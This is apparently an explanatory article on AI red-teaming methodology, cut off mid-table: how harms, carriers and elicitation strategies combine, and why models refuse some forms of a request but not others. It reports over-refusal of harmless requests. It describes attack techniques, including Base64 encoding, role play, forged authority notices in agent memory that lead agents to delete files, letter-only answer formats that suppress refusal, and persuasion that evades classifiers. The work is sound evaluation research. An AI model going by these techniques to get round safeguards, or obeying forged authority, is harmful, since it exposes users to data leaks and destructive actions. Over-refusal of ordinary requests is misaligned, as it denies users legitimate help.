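# Testing each harm across carriers and elicitation strategies in AI red-teaming

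## What harms, carriers and elicitation strategies are

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it cause or assist harm. The system can be a chat model, which only writes replies, or an agent, which also opens files, browses the web, sends mail and runs code. Developers typically run red-teaming themselves, under controlled conditions that distinguish it from a real attack, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025).

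A system can refuse one version of a request and comply with another. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages that had little training text and were not included in its safety training. A tester who tried the same harms only in English would have overestimated the model's safety.

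A refusal is a reply in which the system declines a request. Most studies of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety measures) equate refusing a harmful prompt with being safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that researchers increasingly question this. Equating refusal with safety plainly fails when the request is harmless. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to answer a question about how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming task. Some replies also fall between refusing and complying. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), the judges could label a reply as complied, partial, refused or clarify.

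The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test runs in which the harmful outcome occurs under a stated scoring rule. For a set $D$ of attempts, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{Q_i \in D} I(Q_i),$$

where $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if the system complied with attempt $Q_i$ and 0 if it did not. All the difficulty sits inside $I$. Some studies search the reply for stock phrases of apology, while others have a second language model read it and decide. Jordan compared the two methods on several thousand public test prompts. Phrase-matching put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, against 20.9% when two judge models had to agree, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Anthropic's Opus 5 the error ran the other way, 7.0% against 11.5%. An ASR without its scoring rule is therefore close to useless.

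### Harm, carrier and strategy

Every red-team test has a target harm, which is the outcome the tester tries to bring about, such as leaking data or giving weapons advice. The carrier is what the harmful content arrives in. The elicitation strategy is how the tester tries to get the system to comply, such as by falsely claiming authority or gradually moving from small requests to large ones. The split between carrier and strategy comes from *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for workplace agents. *AGENTS4D* calls the elicitation strategy an "induction strategy".

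Zhou and colleagues use "carrier" to mean only the entry point, which can be the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or a connected tool service. They label content by its immediate carrier, regardless of who wrote it, so a poisoned file fetched by a harmless tool still counts as a file. Content also has a medium (text, image, audio) and often a framing, which is the kind of document or situation it is presented as, such as a short story or a grant application. If a user attaches a photograph of a page from a short story to a message, the entry point is an uploaded file, the medium is an image and the framing is fiction. A tester can change any one of these without changing the other two.

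Medium and strategy can also be varied separately. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, red-teamers wrote their attacks in pairs, one combining text with an image and one in text alone, and were told to use the same strategy for both. Framing is harder to separate from strategy, so it needs a rule. The carrier is what the content arrives in, and the strategy is how the attacker pushes the model to comply. A decent check is to change one and see whether the other can stay the same. A false claim to speak for management is a strategy because an attacker can make it in a chat message, a memo or a web page, and a web page is a carrier because it can contain either a plea or a threat.

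Role-play is hard to classify under this rule because it can be a carrier or a strategy, and a single prompt can easily use it as both. If a request asks for a scene in which a character explains something dangerous, the scene is a carrier because it frames the content as fiction, and the scene doesn't have to include any argument for producing it. If the request gives the model a new identity as a character with no rules, that identity is a strategy because it supplies the reason to comply.

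Published taxonomies classify role play and fiction differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts role play, innocuous-looking context and fiction in one family. Lin and colleagues put role play under "personification", alongside emotional manipulation and false grants of permission, and put storytelling under "virtual simulation", in a different branch of their scheme. *SoK* (2026), which attempts to map all prompt-injection attacks, divides the material into personas, scenario framings and pretexts. None of these schemes is exactly wrong, but counts of "role-play attacks" made under different schemes are barely comparable.

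A tester can remove the persona and keep the scene, then do the reverse. If each makes sense without the other, they are two features, and the tester can vary them separately. If they can't be separated, the tester needs a convention for labeling them. Zhou and colleagues give each case one primary strategy label, for the feature central to the attack, even when several are present. This keeps the labels simple, but a difference in results between two labels may come from a secondary feature that nobody recorded.

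Concealment and encoding are also hard to classify. The same benchmark counts hiding an instruction in a comment or metadata field as a strategy, and likewise writing it in code or cipher, although neither gives the agent a reason to obey. Under the rule above, they could count as properties of the carrier instead. The choice probably matters little as long as a test plan is consistent.

### Who wants the harm

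In direct misuse, the user wants the harm, and the test is whether the system will help. Agents are also exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and someone else has planted instructions in material the agent reads.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email. The harness lets the model call a mail tool, which returns the text of the messages, and then includes that text in the model's next input. The model chooses its next action from an input that contains both the user's request and a stranger's sentences. If one of those sentences is an instruction and the model acts on it, the stranger controls part of what the model does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based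 AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the attacker never touches the channel between user and agent, and only has to place content in a web page, email, document, API response (data that another program sends back) or database record that the agent will read.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as an authority mismatch. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, but not to redefine the task of a user who visits it. On this account, indirect injections are often hidden but do not have to be. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of agents that read email, web pages, code repositories and group chats, includes a case in which an attacker openly asks the agent in a WhatsApp group to transfer cryptocurrency. The request counts as indirect injection because the agent does not work for the attacker.

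The entry point alone does not show who wants the harm. An innocent user may paste a hostile paragraph into the chat window, so that it arrives in the user's own message. A malicious user may type an instruction meant to divert the system from its assigned task, which is direct prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST lists direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and misuse violations separately.

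The distinction changes what counts as a good result. Declining is usually right when a user asks for something harmful. But if an innocent user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a planted instruction, the agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary. Refusing the whole task would let the attacker disrupt the user's work. A test of indirect injection therefore has to specify more than a prompt. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), each of 41 scenarios specified a benign user task, where the injected text would go, the harmful action and the criteria for success. Competitors chose the wording, and with it the strategy.

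### The three layers behind a refusal

When a deployed model declines a request, the refusal may not come from the model itself. Jordan separates three layers: an input classifier, which is a separate program the provider uses to stop requests before or during generation; the model's own written refusal; and a filter that checks the output afterwards. A benchmark that reports one refusal rate may be adding these together.

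How often an input classifier blocks a prompt before the model can answer depends heavily on the model. Over 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, the classifier blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, and Opus 5 itself refused 790, so about half the refusals a user would see came from the classifier. The benchmarks' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 blocked prompts benign. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 input-classifier blocks, two Google Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had none. Output filters acted only four times across all the models. The even split for Opus 5 depends somewhat on the scoring, because a written refusal counted only when both judges agreed on it, and a looser rule would raise the model's share.

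Leaving a layer out can distort a comparison as badly as lumping the layers together. On Jordan's sample from HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 as deployed declined about 98% and 94% of prompts. Counting only the refusals the models wrote makes the safety gap look much wider, at 98.4% against 59.7%, because it omits the 34.6% of Opus 5 prompts that the classifier stopped. On OR-Bench-Hard, where the prompts look dangerous but are safe, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-caution.

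Suppose a tester varies the carrier and finds that a harmful request fails as plain text but succeeds as an image. The model may be more compliant with images, or the classifier may not have recognised the request in that form, and these faults need different fixes. Jordan could tell the model and classifier layers apart because the providers' programming interfaces return stop reasons and error codes, whereas a tester with only a chat window may see only that the answer is missing.

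With agents, the harness can also block an action after the model attempts it. Here too, the scoring rule determines whether that counts as a success for the attacker. In some of the cases that Zhou and colleagues built, an attempt makes the run unsafe even if it is blocked.

### One harm on a grid

For example, a red team could test one harm, an agent leaking a confidential file, by pairing each of three carriers (in this case, entry points) with each of three strategies. Each combination of harm, carrier and strategy is a cell.

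| Carrier | Claimed authority | Urgency | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | a user poses as the manager who owns the file | a user pleads a deadline that leaves no time for checks | a user asks about the file, then for more and more of it |
| Uploaded document | a memo bears a false approval from the personnel office | a note makes the file a condition of finishing on time | a checklist begins with harmless items and ends with the file |
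| Web page | a page poses as the company's own portal | a page warns of a lapsing account unless it receives the file | a series of linked pages, each requesting a little more |

Some of these cells exist in published benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues have an agent merge four policy documents into a conduct manual for new employees. Alongside the documents, they plant a memo with a false claim of HR authority and a table of invented personnel data. The run counts as unsafe if the personnel data appear in the manual or in outgoing email. *LivePI* includes a similar case with email as the carrier, in which a spoofed chain of messages presents the leak as an approved workflow.

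A matched comparison holds the harm fixed and changes one feature of how it is presented. All nine cells of the grid therefore need the same file, the same forbidden destination and the same scoring rule, or a difference between two cells could have several causes. Two cases with the same label can still involve different harms. The benchmark's conduct-manual task also has a web-page version with claimed authority and the label "data leakage", but there the agent would be leaking credentials instead of personnel data. An agent might well guard passwords more closely than a staff table, and a tester who compared the two cases would wrongly attribute that difference to the carrier.

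By that standard, the second and third rows of the grid match each other better than either matches the first. The document and the web page are different entry points, but the user is innocent in both cases. Moving from the user's message to the document changes both the entry point and who wants the file. The last column has its own flaw, because "gradual escalation" means a somewhat different thing in each row. A person in a chat can adjust each request to the previous answer, whereas a checklist escalates on a fixed script.

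Coverage is the share of relevant cells that a test plan exercises and how thoroughly it exercises each. A nine-cell grid for one file grows to eighteen cells if every cell is presented both as text and as an image, and to thirty-six if each of those is given both a fictional and a bureaucratic framing. Some of those cells will make no sense. Zhou and colleagues built only the combinations that fitted coherently into a real task and left observable evidence of whether the harm had occurred. A plan should therefore calculate its share over the cells that could plausibly arise in the system under test.

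## Explanations of why resistance varies

A system may refuse a harmful request under one combination of carrier and elicitation strategy but comply under another for at least five reasons. Safety training may not have covered the form the request took. Another instruction in the prompt may have outweighed refusal. The model may have detected the harm internally but still not refused. An agent may have misjudged who had the authority to instruct it, or a classifier outside the model may have missed the request. Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure, but they make different predictions. Researchers have tested some of them by altering a model's internal workings and measuring how refusal changes, while the evidence for others is mostly that they fit the pattern of results.

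### Safety training that covers too few forms

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Later training, which uses much less data, teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the model therefore acquires many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, which they called mismatched generalisation. If a harmful request arrives in a form that the model can read but hasn't learned to refuse, the model treats it like any other request.

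This theory implies that a more capable model can be less safe against requests in a given form, because a model has to understand the form before it can comply. Wei and colleagues found a case of this when they tested 32 harmful prompts in plain text and in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. In plain text, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each complied with about 3%. In Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the request. GPT-4 could read the Base64 requests and complied with 34%.

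Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request made through the same role plays. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. The training seems to have taught the model to avoid a carrier or strategy more than the harm itself.

These models are now old and the particular attacks are only of historical interest, but the explanation is still relevant. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it by hypothesizing that strategies a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training never covered the combination.

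In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models fail to refuse harmful requests because their form is unfamiliar. If so, translating a request back into a familiar form should restore refusal. They had GPT-4o rewrite each incoming request, including any images, as a plain English instruction. If the model refused the rewritten version, the user got the refusal. Otherwise the model answered the original. On two kinds of attack that spread a request over several images, the success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's NeMo, a widely used guardrail, reduced the attack success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

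Mismatched generalisation predicts this improvement, but the rewriting step changed more than the request's form. The model was also asked to state the request's core intent, and it had two chances to refuse instead of one. Either difference could account for part of the improvement.

Other results from the same study fit the theory less well. Two Gemini 1.5 models complied with 2% to 3% of the harmful text requests in English but none in Welsh or Tamil, although both languages are rare in training data. Google may have included many languages in safety training, or the models may have misunderstood some requests. Across all the models, Broomfield and colleagues judged that replies showed proper understanding of only 45% of text instructions in these two languages, and under 3% of those sent as images. The theory therefore predicts that resistance should be high in familiar forms, lower in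 forms that a model can read but has not learned to refuse, and apparently high again in forms it can't read. A low ASR in that last case reflects incomprehension and may rise with the next model.

Over-refusal is harder for the theory to explain. A Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests presented in the unusual image formats, but under the simple version of the theory, models should refuse less often in unusual formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that formats such as ciphers are more common in safety training than in pretraining, so the model learned to treat the format itself as a sign of harm. This is plausible, but as long as nobody outside the developer knows what the safety data contained, the theory can explain both too little and too much refusal in the same format.

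The decisive experiment would be to train two copies of a model on safety data that differ only in whether they include a given form, then compare how often each copy refuses requests in that form. Equal refusal rates would be strong evidence against mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues could not run this experiment on proprietary models and claim only "indirect confirmation". The theory fits the pattern well and has some experimental support from rewriting, but no one has yet shown that gaps in the training data cause the pattern.

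### Helpfulness against refusal

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is competing objectives. A chat model's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The harmful request may be in plain English, a form that safety training covered thoroughly, but refusing it would mean breaking another instruction or producing an unlikely continuation.

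If this is right, an added instruction should lower refusal only when it conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues checked this with a matched comparison. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the 32 harmful prompts, and Claude v1.3 with 16%, when a set of rules about wording made a normal refusal difficult to write. Neither model complied with any when the researchers inverted the rules to encourage the language of refusal. The differences are only eight and five prompts, but they are hard to explain by length or strangeness, since both versions were long and strange.

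Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. They describe the safety training objective of InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, as including a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term for predicting ordinary text, so the trade-off between safety and other goals is part of the training. Lin and colleagues later traced most families of elicitation strategy to three abilities: completing text, following instructions and generalising to new domains. Chat models need these abilities to be useful, which limits how far a developer can suppress them.

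A newer study, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), found the same effect in an ordinary safety benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were given the questions both with the answer options and as open-ended questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused in most open-ended attempts. Llama's multiple-choice answers to those questions were about as accurate as its answers to the rest.

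Llama refused less often because it was told to reply with only a letter, not because it was shown answer options. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama usually refused and measured the probability that its reply would begin like a refusal. With the options present, this was about 0.5. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability to about 0.05, whether the instruction came from the system or the user. A one-letter reply leaves no room for a refusal, so an innocent instruction competed with safety.

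The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the harm also changes a little. Picking one of four supplied answers helps a user less than writing the answer out, so a model could reasonably refuse the first less often. However, the sharp effect of the format instruction suggests that this isn't the main reason for the difference.

Framing is more ambiguous. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a harmful request disguised as an educational inquiry as an example of competing objectives. On that account, the model still detects the harm, but the helpfulness objective outweighs the safety objective. An educational frame might instead cause the model to treat the request as harmless, in which case the objectives would not conflict. The reply looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. The paper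 describes the two explanations from *Jailbroken* as a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for such failures remain poorly understood.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Each layer of a model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and took the difference, which is a direction in the space of activations. When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga, which one model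 declined to answer because it said yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal changed when the researchers changed the direction, which is causal evidence that the direction controls refusal in these models. This also suggests that a carrier or strategy could turn a refusal into compliance by presenting the request in a way that weakens this one signal, even if the harmful content is intact.

Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that each affect refusal but barely affect one another. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects, which may mean that a model has only a few such directions or that the search was getting harder. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11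 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond a model's abilities. Many of these directions differed substantially, and some were almost at right angles to each other.

Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction still left a refusal rate of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that called for refusal for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core with more specialised features around it, but they say that their interventions do not establish causal mediation. The 2024 result therefore holds in a weaker form, in which changing one direction is enough to change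 how often a model refuses but does not fully explain refusal.

None of this settles whether the direction stands for harm or just for saying no. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two signals in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Information about harm was clearest at the end of the user's instruction, and information about refusal a little later, just before the reply. They scored harm recognition by comparing a request with typical harmful and harmless ones:

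$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}\right)-\cos\left(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h_l$ is the layer-$l$ activation at the end of the instruction, and each $\mu_l$ is the average activation for known examples of that type. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful examples.

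To separate the two signals, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, so a model that recognised harm had to answer yes. For harmless requests, models normally answered no. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer to yes, whereas strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at no. This is good causal evidence that the two signals are separate, at least in small models.

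They then measured both signals on prompts that had bypassed the models' safety measures. Machine-optimised strings and adversarial templates tended to lower the refusal score, and in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harm score itself, so far that the model's activations resembled those for a harmless request. So a model that complies with an elaborately framed request may have represented it as harmful without refusing, or may have represented it as harmless. These measurements are correlational, unlike the intervention that separated the two signals, so they don't prove that a weak signal caused an attack to succeed.

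Zhao and colleagues also trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. This is consistent with harm recognition being separate from refusal.

The multiple-choice study links that carrier to a weaker refusal signal. Epifantsev and colleagues compared Llama's activations with a refusal direction they had extracted from other prompts. For questions the model usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. They then disabled the ten internal components that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. The probability of a reply opening like a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling randomly chosen components in the same layers had almost no effect. This supports the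 idea that choosing a letter suppresses refusal, but the model still put about 65% probability on the correct letter after the intervention. In Qwen3-8B, refusal didn't return at all, so the causal claim rests on a small effect in one model of modest size.

### Who has authority over an agent

Agents often can't recognise an attack from the requested action alone and must also judge the source of the request. An instruction to delete a folder is ordinary if the owner gives it but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) assigns every input a provenance and classifies sources as authorised or unauthorised. For an agent that plans meals and orders ingredients, the user and the pantry database are authorised sources and recipe blogs are not.

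Models cannot reliably make this distinction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural difference between instructions and data, and can't reliably tell where a passage came from. This can cause errors even without an attacker. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes an agent that extracts text from a PDF, mistakes a table header for a code repository's name, and overwrites the name the user chose. The paper attributes such errors to user requests, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and tool outputs all arriving "with equal standing".

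If models gave all instructions equal standing, an instruction would work equally well from any entry point. That would explain why agents are vulnerable but not why their resistance varies. Explaining the variation requires the further assumption that models respond to imperfect cues about trust, such as a label marking text as a tool result or a header claiming to come from an administrator. The same text, aimed at the same harmful action, should then have a higher attack success rate (ASR) at an entry point with weak or misleading cues than at one with clear cues. Finding no difference would be evidence against this explanation. Benchmarks that vary the entry point, such as *AGENTS4D*, can help test it if they keep the harm the same.

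*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a cue directly by placing a forged notice of authority in an agent's stored memory. The agent had a tool for deleting files and a general instruction to follow the most authoritative source. With the forged notice, the agent deleted the files in all 150 trials, whichever of three models it ran on. Without the notice, it deleted them in 0% of trials on GPT-4.1-mini, 36% on GPT-5.1 and 62% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

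Much of this effect came from the agents' readiness to act on whatever was in memory, so it doesn't prove that claimed authority is powerful. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted files in most trials without any forged notice. In one of the study's matched controls, which didn't ask the models to reflect first, the researchers replaced the notice with a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. All ten model endpoints they tested carried it out. The carrier, memory, may therefore have mattered more than the strategy of claiming authority, and testing only the forged notice would have made the strategy look more important than it was.

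In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, models asked to inspect their context could flag an authority claim as forged. But they could not verify a claim from the text alone, because a careful forger can copy any marks of a real notice. The paper therefore recommends enforcing permissions outside the model.

A blanket rule against obeying outside content would block some legitimate requests. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that a user can legitimately delegate, for example by telling an agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe's instructions then carry the user's authority within that task. The rule would also fail to stop some attacks. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), hostile data can corrupt the details of an action, such as the arguments that an agent passes to a tool, even if the agent never follows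 an outside instruction. For example, an attacker could supply a false account number for a payment that the user requested.

This explanation rests on different kinds of evidence. A model reads its whole context as one sequence, which is a fact about how these systems work. The memory experiment supports a causal claim about the contents of the record, since the researchers changed the record and behaviour changed. Unlike the refusal studies, which show how models represent harm internally, it doesn't show how a model represents trust.

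### Classifiers outside the model

Some variation may come from input classifiers rather than the model itself. Jordan's measurements showed that an input classifier can account for a large share of the refusals a user sees. If a classifier reads the user's messages but not tool results or images, a harm that it blocks in chat could still reach the model through those other channels. A classifier can also read a channel but fail to interpret its contents. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

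Zhao and colleagues compared two detectors across strategies, using prompts that had succeeded against each of three models. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard, their own detector, uses the attacked model's internal harm score. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each detector identified as harmful.

| Model attacked | Detector | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Templates |
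|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the optimised strings but very few of the persuasion prompts. A system that relied on it would look secure or vulnerable depending on which strategy the tester chose. Part of the gap may arise because persuasion rewrites the request and may make it milder. But Latent Guard did much better on the same prompts, so some of them were evidently still harmful.

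These results show that classifiers work better against some strategies than others. The claim about channels is still a conjecture, since neither this study nor Jordan's varied the entry point while holding the content fixed. Developers can easily test it by running the same cells with the classifier on and off. If the difference between two entry points disappears when the classifier is off, the classifier caused it, and if it persists, the cause lies in the model or the harness.

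### Refusing a formulation and avoiding a harm

Under all five explanations, a model can refuse the familiar version of a request without having a general disposition to avoid the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes behavioural safety, which is refusal of specific formulations, from structural safety, which is robust avoidance of the harm itself. A benchmark that presents each harm in one standard wording measures behavioural safety, but people often read the result as a measure of structural safety.

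Broomfield and colleagues, whose work Kaur draws on, offer a definition that testers can apply. It links each input $x$ in one set to an input $y$ in another that has the same meaning and is equally harmful, for example by translating a message or splitting it over several turns. The system is safe across that link if a safe response to $x$ guarantees a safe response to $y$. Claude 3 Opus clearly fell short when they compared the same content in one turn and in several. Of the successful attacks on it, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn, so a safe response in one format did not guarantee a safe response in the other.

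The definition requires only consistency, which isn't enough to make a model safe. A model that complies with every harmful request satisfies it trivially, because it never gives a safe response that would have to carry over. A model that refuses everything, including harmless requests, also satisfies it. A consistency score therefore means little without the refusal rate on plain harmful requests and the error rate on benign ones.

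The two accounts also differ on which variations count. Kaur includes role play among the variations that reveal a lack of structural safety, alongside past-tense, multilingual and encoded versions. Broomfield and colleagues require the meaning to stay the same, so they exclude attacks based on competing objectives, which can change it greatly. On this stricter view, a model that refuses a bare request but answers a fictional or persuasive one is not necessarily inconsistent, because a scene in which a character mentions a poison is not a usable recipe for it. Before treating such a pair as evidence about structural safety, a tester has to check that answering the second request would do as much harm as answering the first.

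## Experiments that keep the harm and change the wording, medium or language

A model's ASR on an image benchmark may differ from its ASR on a text benchmark because the harms, the authors or the scoring rules differ. A matched comparison removes most of these explanations, because the tester presents one set of harms in two ways and averages the change:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{B}-p_i^{A}\right)$$

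Here $n$ is the number of harms, and $p_i^{A}$ and $p_i^{B}$ are the shares of runs in which the model complied with harm $i$ under presentations A and B. A harm adds zero if the model refuses it in both forms or complies in both. Because the tester chose the presentation, a reliable difference is good evidence that presentation caused it, as long as both versions ask for the same thing and the model understands both. Most of the weaknesses in the experiments below involve one of these two requirements.

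### Rewording requests for scientific misconduct

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, used both correlations and a matched experiment, so their study shows what the experiment adds. They started with SciIntBench, a set of 270 research scenarios, each with four improper requests, ranging from blatant to covert, and one legitimate request. They labelled the improper requests for nine features of wording and looked for features that correlated with refusal. Models refused questions about whether an action was acceptable about 33 percentage points more often than instructions to carry it out. Refusal rates were 9 points higher when the request included the facts that the output would hide, and 7 points higher when it included the requester's motive.

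A request that spells out the hidden facts may differ from other requests in ways that nobody labelled. Meguimtsop and Acuna therefore picked 50 requests for each of four features and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to change only that feature. Fable refused to rewrite 40 of the 200. GPT-5.5 checked the other 160 and passed 116, in which the intended feature had changed and the other main features linked to refusal had not. Eight models from six providers then received both versions.

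| Change to the request | Requests | Refusal before | Refusal after | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction becomes a question about whether the act is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% | +36 (29.7 to 42.2) |
| The request states the facts it would conceal | 32 | 49% | 65% | +16 (10.6 to 21.9) |
| The request states the user's motive | 39 | 55% | 63% | +8 (3.5 to 12.2) |
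| A goal of misleading others becomes a goal of improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% | −3 (−9.6 to 5.8) |

The largest effect, the rise to 88%, is the least informative about presentation because much of it may reflect a change of task. Someone who asks whether an act is acceptable wants a judgement, not the act carried out as an instruction would require. A model that answers "no, that would be misconduct" has given no improper help. The judges had to choose between refusal and meaningful assistance, so they probably counted many such answers as refusals.

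Stating the hidden facts is a better test, because the user still wants the same misleading text. The 16-point rise is also larger than the 9 points that the correlation suggested. This isn't quite a pure change of wording, since the longer version also gives the model more evidence of what is wrong. But lack of evidence can't fully explain why the models comply. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the eight models directly whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, the models flagged 91% of the most covert requests. They refused only about a third of those requests when asked to carry them out.

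That gap fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. The models also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so part of the 91% reflects a tendency to answer yes. They were also asked the question in a separate conversation, so they may not have recognised the problem while writing the improper text.

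A further experiment partly addresses this gap. Meguimtsop and Acuna added a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that told the models to assess each request before responding. Refusal of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusal of legitimate ones rose only from 2% to 6%. On the most covert requests, DeepSeek V3.2's refusal rate rose from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 apparently could tell that these requests were improper but mostly did not act on it unless prompted. That can't fully explain Llama 4 Maverick's results, because it still didn't refuse most of these requests when prompted.

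Selection also affects the rewriting experiment, because Fable's 40 refusals probably removed the more blatant requests. Only 13 requests remain in the goal row, too few to tell whether the stated goal matters. Every row also covers far fewer harms than responses, because eight models answered each request.

### Framing against subject matter

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) compares how much the presentation and the content of a request affect refusal. Kanke asked four models to deflect 80 claims with rhetorical tricks, namely pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The claims ranged from plain facts, such as the capital of Japan, to contested political opinions and falsehoods. Kanke presented every claim to each model in seven framings, with five samples of each combination, and collected 23,990 replies.

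DeepSeek V4 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 almost never refused. The other two models varied enormously.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused | Mean of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named trick | 37.6% | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 46.3% |
| Same, as a teaching example | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, with a declared wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 41.8% |
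| Model chooses among three tricks | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Deflection with no trick named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% | 40.7% |

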